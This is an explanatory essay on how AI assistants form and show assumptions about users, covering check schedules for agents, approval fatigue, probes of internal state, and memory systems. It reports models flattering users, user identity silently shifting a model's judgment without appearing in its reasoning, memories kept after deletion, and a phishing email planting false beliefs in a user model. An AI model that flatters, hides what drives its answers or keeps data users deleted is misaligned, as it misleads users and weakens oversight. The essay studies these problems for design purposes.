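Good questions can have a downside that users don't notice. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a condition stated in the task. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that fit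 their answer but couldn't be installed in time.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about. Their recommendations also matched their preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of more personal recommendations. Either way, after replying "Finance", the manager may be less likely to notice that the draft email also goes to a contractor who shouldn't see the figures.

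### How often to check a long task

Horvitz's thresholds apply to one decision at a time. In a task with many steps, a mistake in step two can make every later step wrong, so the agent also has to decide how much to do before the user checks its work again.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each to see how they deal with such mistakes. Most looked at the result to *confirm* it. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps to *diagnose* the first mistake, told the agent how to *correct* it, and waited while it *redid* the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better. One participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself."

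Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time between the last step the user confirmed, i, and the end of the task, if the next check comes after step j:

> T(i, j) = C + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

- C is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step j.
- V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end of the task, using the best schedule of checks from there. V(m − 1) is the same from the step before the mistake.
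- D is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, where the first mistake is.
- F is the time to tell the agent how to fix it.
- R is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, then P(no mistake) is p^(j − i), and P(first mistake at m) is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). Each extra check adds another C, but checking less often makes D and R larger when something goes wrong. An algorithm works backwards from the last step, finding the best place for the next check from each point.

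Suppose the manager's assistant needs ten steps and gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes all ten without a mistake in about 35% of attempts (0.9^10). In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues used 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. The example leaves out F, which doesn't affect the best schedule, and the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

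If she checks every step, each takes an average of t seconds, where t = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 10 + t). She always confirms, and one time in ten she also inspects the step, waits for the agent to redo it, and confirms again. That gives t ≈ 12.6, or about 126 seconds for the whole task. Applying the formula to other schedules gives these averages, rounded to the nearest second:

| When she checks | Confirming and inspecting | Waiting for redone work | Total |
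|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 114 | 11 | 126 |
| After steps 4, 7 and 10 | 45 | 26 | 71 |
| Only at the end | 35 | 61 | 96 |

The middle row shows the best possible schedule, although the exact timing of the checks hardly matters. A schedule with one check halfway and another at the end comes to about 72 seconds. If the assistant gets 99% of steps right, a single check at the end is best and comes to about 18 seconds.

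The total counts a second of waiting the same as a second of attention. If the manager does other work while the assistant redoes its steps, checking only at the end takes 35 seconds of her attention and the "best" schedule takes 45. The "best" schedule would also require her to return to the task more often. But the example assumes that confirming ten steps takes no longer than confirming three, which understates the time needed for the check at the end.

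### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images or played a cooking game in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Average completion time was 13.5% shorter with checks along the way (229 seconds) than with a check only at the end (265 seconds). Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

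The time saved depended on where the mistake was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for those in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. A misunderstanding of the request is usually an early mistake, because it affects the work from the start. If the assistant opens the wrong draft in step one, a check after step four will save much more time than a check after step nine.

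The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and checks would only add time to those. Participants also had no other work to return to. Most said the checks didn't disrupt their flow, but the checks might disrupt someone who is busy with another task, such as writing a budget.

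The formula also assumes that a user who checks will notice any mistake. In the initial study, people missed an error in 5 of the 40 runs. Two of these involved hotels. One hotel cost slightly more than necessary but had better transport links, so it was hard to say whether choosing it was a mistake.

### Hearing progress without having to decide

Progress updates don't always add to the user's burden. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested this with 45 people using a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car. In one task, the driver asked for a route to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant worked silently and then gave a full answer. The other announced its planned steps and results every five seconds, in messages such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts."

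Both versions took the same time, 26 or 45 seconds depending on the task, but people rated the version with updates about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale. They also rated the overall experience higher and trusted the assistant slightly more. The researchers had expected the updates to make the assistant more effort to use, but ratings of task load were about 4 points lower out of 100. Most of the drop came from lower frustration, and mental demand didn't change significantly. The results were similar whether participants were only listening or also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

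The updates asked for no decisions, so the experiment shows that hearing about progress can be pleasant, but it doesn't show whether people like having to approve it. The assistant followed a script and participants read out requests written for them, so the study couldn't test whether they would have noticed if the assistant had picked the wrong Mr Bergheim. Still, "I have found Lukas Bergheim" lets a driver object to a guess without having to answer a question. When a guess is easy to reverse, showing it this way may take less effort from the user than a request for approval.

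In interviews afterwards, participants wanted the assistant to ask when a request was ambiguous or a mistake would be costly. One said a lot can go wrong with emails. Another just wanted the faster option when choosing between fast-food stops. Many expected to need fewer updates once the assistant had proved reliable. Some found updates annoying during podcasts or with a passenger in the car, while others wanted them even with music on.

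### Approving without reading

People who have to approve many small actions by a coding agent can end up approving dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the actions are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. A test with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

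The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check to replace most of these requests. But the fall in the catch rate during a session is consistent with habituation, and even the early rate is below the 30% at which displaying a guess stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Users may, however, catch wrong assumptions at a different rate than dangerous commands.

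People treat plans differently from permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan comes up less often than a permission request and covers more of the work, so people may find it more worth reading. They may also reject a plan because they changed their minds or thought of something better, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes they catch.

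Some people may be replacing routine approvals with watching the AI agent and stepping in. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and stepping in takes less clicking, but it only works if users are watching at the right moment.

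### Making checks cheaper

The best-supported way to reduce the burden on users is to ask and show less. The search experiments suggest dropping poor questions, and the permission data suggest that asking people to approve safe actions makes them less careful with other requests. An assistant could leave out the greeting and show the manager only the recipients, the draft it chose and how it will treat the figures.

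A default spares the user a decision. If the assistant fills in "Sending: keep as draft", she needs to act only if she wants something else. But in the earlier experiment with editable plans, some participants left the plan alone because it looked fine, so a default should do little harm if nobody reads it. Keeping a draft is a suitable default for this reason, unlike sending to the whole mailing list.

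Grouping questions means fewer interruptions, but each one takes more effort. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people took 38% less time per check when they had fewer steps to look at. Some of the drivers in the other experiment found small updates easier to absorb than one long answer. Neither experiment compared grouped questions with separate ones. For the manager's report, it makes sense for the assistant to group the few questions that affect the whole task and ask them before it starts, when a correction saves the most work.

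Users can also set the threshold for interruptions. The drivers wanted this, and several asked for a way to mute the assistant. Claude Code already has such controls. By June 2026, nearly half of its command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A separate setting for each kind of action would let the manager silence questions about wording and still see the recipients before an email goes out.

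## Does the display show what actually drives the answer?

Checking a list of assumptions protects the manager only if the assistant acts on that list. Suppose the list shows "Readers: finance team", which is right, so she leaves it alone. But the folder also contains a training guide, and the assistant writes as if for new staff, filling the report with definitions of terms like "gross margin". She couldn't have caught the mistake by reading the list, because the assumption behind it wasn't there. Editing the list can fail too, since if it showed "Readers: new staff" and she changed that to "finance team", the definitions might stay in the report.

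A *faithful display* shows the assumptions that actually influence the assistant's output, whether or not they are correct. If the assistant wrote for new staff but the user had other readers in mind, "Readers: new staff" would be a faithful display of a wrong assumption, and the user could correct it.

A display can get its entries from three places:

| Source | How it works | What can go wrong |
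|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | The model describes what it assumes | The description may sound right but have had no effect on the answer |
| A written list in the prompt | The model receives the list along with the request | Something else in the prompt may outweigh an entry |
| A reading of the internal state | Another program estimates the assumption from the numbers the model computes | The program may pick up something the model doesn't use |

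### Asking the model

The easiest way to get a list of a model's assumptions about what users want is to ask the model. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked language models what people wanted when they wrote messages such as "Am I in the wrong?" For messages about personal problems, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". This assumption could help explain why models so often tell people they did nothing wrong, but it may be a poor guess, because people in the same study expected more objective answers from an AI than from another person.

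When people chose the best of three descriptions that GPT-4o had written of a user, they rated the accuracy of their choice at 4.3 out of 5 on average. But a description can fit the user without having influenced the answer, so the team looked for matching patterns in the models' internal numbers. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how much the models flattered people.

Cheng and colleagues strengthened a model's pattern for "the user is seeking objectivity", expecting the model to flatter less, but it flattered more. A switch labelled "Wants an objective answer" that strengthened this pattern would give users more flattery when they turned it on.

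*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting its internal state or making up a plausible story. To test this, the researchers planted a known concept in the model's internal numbers and asked whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes named the concept correctly. So a model's account of its internal state can be accurate, but a designer can't assume that any particular account is.

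### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assistant could build its list of assumptions from that text. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found an influence that such a list would usually miss. They gave Claude tasks that had nothing to do with who was asking, along with details that identified the user as one of 280 people, such as an email address and a short note about the person's job.

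When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude's reported confidence that it would do what it had just said it would fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it fell by 5 points. Claude was also less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, so the name affected its judgment of what she intended.

The reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.8%. The researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the full text might have mentioned it more often. They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models. When she was the user, 22 models reported lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. GLM-4.6 mentioned recognising the user in 64% of its reasoning texts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models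 in the comparison did so in fewer than 3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, also recent, did so in 63%.

Most of these effects are small, and few users are famous enough to cause them. But they show that a detail can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. The manager's job title might make the assistant more cautious about cutting her sentences, and she wouldn't learn this from a list the assistant compiled from its reasoning.

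### When a written instruction isn't enough

Interfaces such as IntentFlow put the list of assumptions into the prompt, but the model may not follow every entry. In *IDEA*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models follow an instruction to ignore one factor in a decision. They changed that factor, kept the others the same, and compared how far the model's answer moved with and without the instruction.

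The instruction removed only 6% to 43% of the factor's influence, depending on the model and how it was asked. A factor that had moved the probability of an answer by 20 percentage points would still have moved it by at least 11. The models were fairly small versions of Qwen3, and stronger ones would probably follow the instruction better. Still, an entry such as "Ignore last quarter's recipients" might only partly work, because it also asks the model to disregard something it can see.

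IDEA, their alternative, takes the final decision away from the language model. For a loan application, it works like this:

1. The model lists yes-or-no factors that matter, such as stable employment and a good credit history.
2. It judges how likely approval is for up to 256 combinations of these factors, using phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
3. A statistical procedure works out a number for each phrase and a weight for each factor.
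4. For a new applicant, the model decides which factors are present, and a formula calculates the probability of approval.

> probability = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Each f is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it isn't. Its weight is β, and γ adjusts for pairs of factors that matter more or less in combination. The starting value is α, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. An expert can exclude credit history by setting its β and all its γ values to 0. The formula then can't use that factor, even if the language model would have used it.

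The guarantee covers only the formula. The language model still identifies which factors are present, and the largest version matched human judgments 86% of the time. Factors also overlap, so after an expert removes credit history, stable employment may still carry some of the same information.

He and colleagues then gave experts 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong. The experts removed factors they considered irrelevant or added missing ones, which corrected 38 cases. A model that reasoned step by step corrected 12 when it received the same advice in words.

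This is good evidence that editing the numbers changed more decisions, but weaker evidence that it improved them. Each case had only two possible answers, so any edit that changed IDEA's wrong answer made it right. The experiment included only cases that IDEA had got wrong, so it can't show how many correct answers the same edits would have spoiled. In the earlier experiment with editable plans, people's edits did spoil some correct answers, as in the alarm example.

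The experiment also tested decisions with factors that experts could judge as relevant or irrelevant. But no expert can look up how much editing the manager wants, and a rewritten report isn't a weighted sum of yes-or-no factors. The method fits a smaller part of her request, such as whether to send the email or keep it as a draft, but ordinary software can enforce that choice more simply.

### TalkTuner and linear probes

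TalkTuner, a chatbot dashboard that Yida Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, showed the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which it read from the model's internal state. It ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The estimates changed as the conversation went on, and the user could override them.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple program that estimates something from one of these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability:

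> probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from the model, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Suppose a layer produced three numbers, 2, −1 and 3, and a probe for "has a university degree" had weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.2, with b = 0. The total would be 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, which σ converts to a probability of about 65%. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

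To find the weights, the team needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had language models play users with particular traits. They then trained probes to recover those traits from LLaMa2Chat's internal numbers. The probes they used to read the traits were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations outside the training data.

The weights can also be used to change the estimate. In the small example, adding them to the model's three numbers gives 2.5, 0 and 3.2, which raises the total to 1.89 and the probability to about 87%. The model then continues its calculation from the altered numbers, so its answer may change too. TalkTuner made these edits with a separate set of probes, called control probes. The edits succeeded on 93% to 100% of the 30 test questions for each trait.

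In one case, a user asked about travelling to Hawaii. When the chatbot's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, direct flights disappeared from the answer. The user hadn't asked for the cheapest trip, and nothing in the answer indicated that the chatbot had left out an option because of that estimate.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below its accuracy on role-played conversations. Participants valued seeing the estimates, which helped them spot biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Some were uncomfortable with a chatbot making such estimates at all. Others preferred to see the estimates and be able to change them if the chatbot was going to make them anyway.

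All four entries describe the user's traits rather than what the user wants. If the manager learns that the assistant takes her for a graduate in her forties, she still doesn't know whether it plans a light edit or a rewrite. A trait can influence the assistant's guess about intent, as the flights example suggests, but it is simpler for a user to ask for direct flights than to change their social class on a dashboard.

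### A model of the user or of their words?

The probes could be accurate even if LLaMa2Chat wasn't estimating anything about its users. Fernanda Viégas, one of TalkTuner's creators, raised this problem in a talk (Viegas (2024)), using the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as an example. The probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it might only be detecting a word associated with wealth.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier on only the text of the role-played conversations, without the model's internal numbers. The classifier used short sequences of letters or words and identified the traits with 92% to 98% accuracy, about as well as the TalkTuner probes. The conversations made the traits so obvious that the probes could hardly have done better than the text classifier. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy doesn't establish whether the model represents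 its users' traits.

TalkTuner's control results are better evidence because they show that changing the model's internal numbers changes its answer. But a large enough change could affect the answer even if the model hadn't been using the displayed estimate. To justify a display, researchers need to show that the estimate predicts what the model does when its internal numbers are left alone, and that editing the estimate changes what the model does next.

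### Newer models and guesses closer to intent

TalkTuner's model is several generations old, but in *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar patterns in several other open models. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, went further by checking the readings against the model's behaviour. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that they live in Japan. The answer shows which assumption the model acted on, even if that assumption is wrong.

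Researchers trained a *decoder*, a second language model that answers questions about the assistant model's internal state, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" On real conversations with the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, the decoder's answer about the user's gender matched the model's behaviour 73% of the time. It matched the user's actual gender only 61% of the time, so the decoder was partly picking up the model's mistaken assumptions, which a faithful display should show.

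When asked directly, the smaller model gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time. For the larger model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while the model itself was right 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% when given multiple choice. The larger model may have learned not to state a guess about gender because the subject is sensitive. In that case, its own account would leave out an assumption that still affected its answers. Even so, the decoder's 47% accuracy is too low for its guesses to be shown to users.

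Choi and colleagues also built a decoder that read user traits well from a single middle layer of the model. But when they altered the model's internal numbers until this decoder reported a new trait, the model kept answering as if the user had the old one. Editing with a decoder that read every layer did change the model's behaviour. A dashboard using either decoder would show the user that the edit had worked.

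The 13 user attributes guessed in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) include some that are closer to intent: whether the user means well, whether they want the truth or just confirmation, and what kind of evidence they prefer. These are still broad categories, and the manager couldn't learn from any of them what the assistant takes "clean up" to mean.

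For each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts, researchers had a model answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained a compressed list of 128 numbers to carry those answers to a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation or prompt. If the copy gave the same answers, the numbers must have contained the information it needed, so changing them was a way to edit the model's picture of the user.

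In Llama 3.1, changing one attribute this way switched the model's answer about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an edit to the original internal numbers and 13% for a random change. But the model's answers about the other 12 attributes also changed, 37% of the time on average. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since learning that a user went to university might also lead someone to expect more sophisticated reasoning. Others would surprise the user. For example, the patterns for "means well" and "trusts AI" were almost the same, so an edit to one would tend to change the other. Edits to whether the user means well also affected how readily the model refused requests, so a mistaken edit could change more than the style of an answer.

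The experiment also shows that a probe's accuracy depends on the conversations used to train it. When Holmov and colleagues trained ordinary probes on messages that stated or strongly hinted at a trait, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering what the model had inferred in ordinary conversations. TalkTuner's role-played users also made their traits obvious, which may be one reason its estimates were less accurate with real people.

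All these methods need access to a model's internal numbers. A company can build them into its own assistant, but someone who uses a commercial model through an API usually can't.

### How to test a display

Developers can test any of the three kinds of display without knowing how the model works inside. They change one assumption and check that the output changes as predicted and that nothing else does. For the manager's assistant, the test could go like this:

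1. Run the request 20 times with the same list, and note how much the results vary.
2. Choose one entry to change, such as "light corrections" to "rewrite". Before running anything, write down what should change and what should stay the same.
3. Make the change and run the request another 20 times.
4. Compare the two sets of results.

The repeated runs matter because a language model can give different results for the same request. Writing down the prediction first matters because some side effects are correct. If the manager changes the recipients from finance to the whole mailing list, for example, the covering email may need a different greeting. Here are invented results for changing the amount of editing, where each number counts the runs that differed from a typical result with the original list:

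| Part of the result | Should it change? | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the report | Yes | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Figures | No | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Recipients | No | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tone of the covering email | No | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The entry works, because changing it nearly always changed the wording. But it also affects the tone of the email, perhaps because the assistant applies "rewrite" to everything it writes. The developer could rename the entry "Editing of the report" and repeat the test, or add a separate entry for the email.

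Ordinary software can enforce the entries for recipients and sending. Whether the assistant follows the entries for the amount of editing and the intended readers still depends on the model, so those entries need the most testing.

A list can pass this test and still be incomplete, since the test changes only what is on it. To look for missing entries, developers can leave the list alone and change other inputs, such as the name in the manager's email signature, the other files in the folder, or any profile of her that the assistant has stored. Zhong and colleagues did much the same when they changed only the user's identity. If removing the training guide from the folder makes the definitions disappear from the report, the assistant had assumed something about the readers that its list didn't show.

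## What changes when an assistant remembers the user between conversations?

An assistant with memory can carry instructions over between conversations, so if the manager says in October that the figures must stay as they are, she may not have to repeat it in January. The assistant can carry over a wrong guess just as easily, and by January she has probably forgotten the conversation that led to the guess.

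Suppose that in October she wants only finance to get the report, because the board hasn't approved the figures. A lasting assumption can form in four steps:

1. The assistant picks out a detail that looks useful for later: "the team" means finance.
2. It stores the detail as a short note and leaves out the reason.
3. In January she again writes "send it to the team", and the assistant retrieves the note because it matches the request.
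4. It addresses the email to the six people in finance, although the board has now approved the figures and she wants the whole mailing list to have them.

The guess was right in October. It became wrong because the note kept the conclusion and lost the circumstances.

### What ChatGPT has saved about people

People rarely ask an assistant to save these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports a similar share, 5%, for 7,051 memories of 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams looked for words such as "remember", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but ChatGPT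 clearly saved most memories unasked. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older memory system, which kept a list of separate entries.

Most of the notes stayed close to what people had written. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge them, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of the low ratings were too low because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. Other notes did assume too much. For example, when someone wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", though the request might have been for a friend's party.

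The judge also compared each memory with ChatGPT's earlier memories of the same person, so one wrong memory could count as support for the next. On average, 63% of the words in a memory appeared in the user's messages from that conversation. Including words from earlier memories raised this to 84%, and the researchers suggest that old memories may shape new ones.

Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had stored some passing complaints as lasting facts, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but don't report how often this happened. Symptoms made up 16% of the health-related conversations but only 4% of the health-related memories, so ChatGPT seems to have stored symptoms less often than other health details.

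### What users can see and change

ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Many users see a summary that ChatGPT keeps updating, instead of the old list. OpenAI said in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of the new system, that the system was meant to deal with stale and incorrect memories, among other problems.

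Users can correct the summary by typing in a box or highlighting a passage. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but leaves the original source in place. A list of the chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer may appear under it. OpenAI warns that both the summary and this list can be incomplete. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and remove the information anywhere else it appears.

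Since August 2026, Anthropic has had Claude keep its memory as a set of short topic files, which users can read, edit or delete one at a time. Claude now saves things during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user correcting an employer's old name once, so that Claude gets it right in every later conversation. Each project also has its own memory, so an assumption from one piece of work is less likely to turn up in another.

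According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can also search old chats on paid plans, and it cites the ones it uses. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories Claude made from it. Deleting a memory presumably doesn't delete the chat either, so Claude could pick up the same guess from that chat again.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can type in things they want Gemini to remember and choose whether it uses their past chats. They can also ask "Did you use any info from past chats" after an answer, according to 9to5Google (2026). Google tells users to remove something Gemini has remembered by deleting the chats that contain it, so fixing one wrong conclusion means losing the rest of the conversation too.

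A lasting assumption can therefore take several forms. The manager can edit it if it is saved as an entry she can read, whether she asked the assistant to save it or the assistant did so unasked. But the assistant may instead draw the conclusion again each time it reads an old chat, or the assumption may exist only in the assistant's internal numbers, like the traits that TalkTuner displayed. Then she has no entry to edit, and can only delete the chat or correct the assistant again in the new one.

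### How much stays out of sight

To measure the hidden part, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, invented two people with 83 kinds of personal detail, such as an employer or an illness. They chose unusual details that an assistant couldn't easily guess, and worked them into ordinary conversations with five assistants in June and July 2026. Then they read each assistant's memory page and asked the assistant what it knew, first in general and then about one detail at a time. Finally, they deleted everything and asked again.

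The first two columns of figures show the share of the 83 details. The last two show how often an answer to a question about one detail revealed that detail.

| Assistant | On the memory page | Found by any of these methods | Revealed before deletion | Revealed after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 81% | 35% | 27% |
| Claude | 25% | 31% | 10% | 1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 40% | 25% | 24% |
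| Gemini | 0% | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| Replika | 39% | 59% | 26% | 13% |

The ChatGPT page showed about half of what ChatGPT had kept. Claude's page was the closest to complete. The researchers had turned off the use of past chats for these first three columns, so old conversations shouldn't account for the gap. Anthropic has since replaced the system they tested, and OpenAI was starting to replace its own at the time.

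Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and Gemini, but hardly at all for Copilot. The Copilot result may not be typical, since its rate fell from 33% to 2% after a different set of conversations. OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through its systems, which may explain some of what ChatGPT still revealed.

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion, but a correction could fail in other ways. If the manager changes "finance" to "the whole mailing list", the assistant may still have several old chats that contradict the new entry. None of these three studies shows how often people open their memory page or fix what they find there. The catch rate for stored assumptions is still unknown, and it matters more than the rate for a single request because a stored mistake repeats.

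Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which is how the 80 ChatGPT users obtained their records. Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments of a person, so these rights can cover a guess like "User likes Nirvana". But neither article requires companies to give users an editable list. If an assistant draws a conclusion afresh each time without storing it, there may be no record to copy or correct.

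### General User Models

An assistant can also learn about people from what they do on their computers. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from almost anything on the user's computer, including emails and screenshots. Its General User Model, or GUM, is a collection of plain-English statements about the user, each with a confidence score. The work continues Horvitz's earlier research. Gumbo, an assistant the team built on top of the GUM, uses his expected-utility calculation to decide when to offer help.

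The model develops like this:

1. A filter checks each new observation against what the system knows of the user's privacy habits, and blocks things like a bank password.
2. A language model proposes statements, explains its reasoning, and gives each one a confidence score and a decay score for how quickly it will go out of date.
3. The system retrieves older statements on the same subject.
4. The language model compares old and new, then rewrites the statements and their scores.

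Old statements count for less when the system searches its collection:

> adjusted relevance = relevance × e^(−2 × decay score × age in days)

With a decay score of 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after one day, 37% after five days, and practically none after three months. This rate suits a temporary statement such as "is debugging a memory leak", but the manager's rule about figures would need a score very close to zero, or fresh evidence each quarter. An application can also switch the decay off.

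Eighteen people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged the accuracy of a sample of the statements it produced. They rated 76% as correct, including every statement with the highest confidence score. Some statements, such as where someone worked, were easy to get right, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is useful.

The team also measured calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one). At 90% confidence, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for a correct statement and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that couldn't retrieve older statements scored 0.36, although it was nearly as accurate (73%). Checking new guesses against old ones therefore improved the confidence scores more than the accuracy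 of the guesses.

The Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) that Gumbo would have scored by giving every statement 76% confidence, although Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated. In a second study, five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of its statements as correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement 50% confidence. Mostly, it gave true statements too little confidence. That is safer than overconfidence, but an assistant relying on those scores would ask the manager about many things it already had right.

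Gumbo had a Memory page where people could read, edit and delete its statements about them, and add their own. The system stored its evidence and reasoning for each statement, but participants still found it hard to tell where some of the judgments came from. The study measured whether the statements were accurate, but didn't test whether people corrected the wrong ones or whether Gumbo then behaved differently. Two of the five participants sometimes forgot that Gumbo was recording them, so people might not check such a page regularly.

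One error in the email study shows why they might need to. The system mistook the contents of a phishing email for a participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. Anyone who can email the manager could add to a model like this, even if she never opens the message.

### Guesses that people would rather not see

Some correct statements were unwelcome. The system concluded from delivery receipts that one person valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. A participant said of such statements that "it feels kind of weird seeing this in writing." In the screen study, Gumbo wrote that one person was struggling to fix bugs, and that person found the statements judgmental. It wrote that another was unhappy at work. Someone else felt "validated" by a note about stress, and another participant would have hidden anything about ability, even if it was true, and kept only the suggestions.

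Hiding a statement spares the user's feelings, but the assistant can still act on what it has hidden. If Gumbo infers that someone is unhappy at work, that may affect its suggestions, and a user who can't see the inference can't explain that it was just a bad week. Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether to show the raw statements, a gentler version or nothing. One compromise would be to keep sensitive statements off the main screen but let users look them up.

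An assistant can also avoid storing sensitive details. Claude leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and then displays a notice each time it saves something about them. It never saves some information, such as immigration status. Policies like this need testing. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive details unless someone asked, yet Dash and colleagues found health, religion or similar information in about 7% of the memories. That figure is approximate because the model that labelled the memories agreed with human readers only 74% of the time.

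### When a passing wish becomes a preference

People change their minds, and an assistant that relies on a stored profile can keep acting on what they wanted last month. About half the memories in the same study were about the user's state of mind, and 73% of those were desires. Dash and colleagues treat desires as fairly durable, but one like "wants cheap meal ideas" might last only a week.

Repetition can make this worse. In an example from the GUM paper, the system notes that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then sees the user send recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also with a confidence of 6. From these two tentative observations it derives a settled trait, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10 and a lower decay score than either. That may well be true of this user, but the same process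 could turn two hurried quarters into "prefers light edits".

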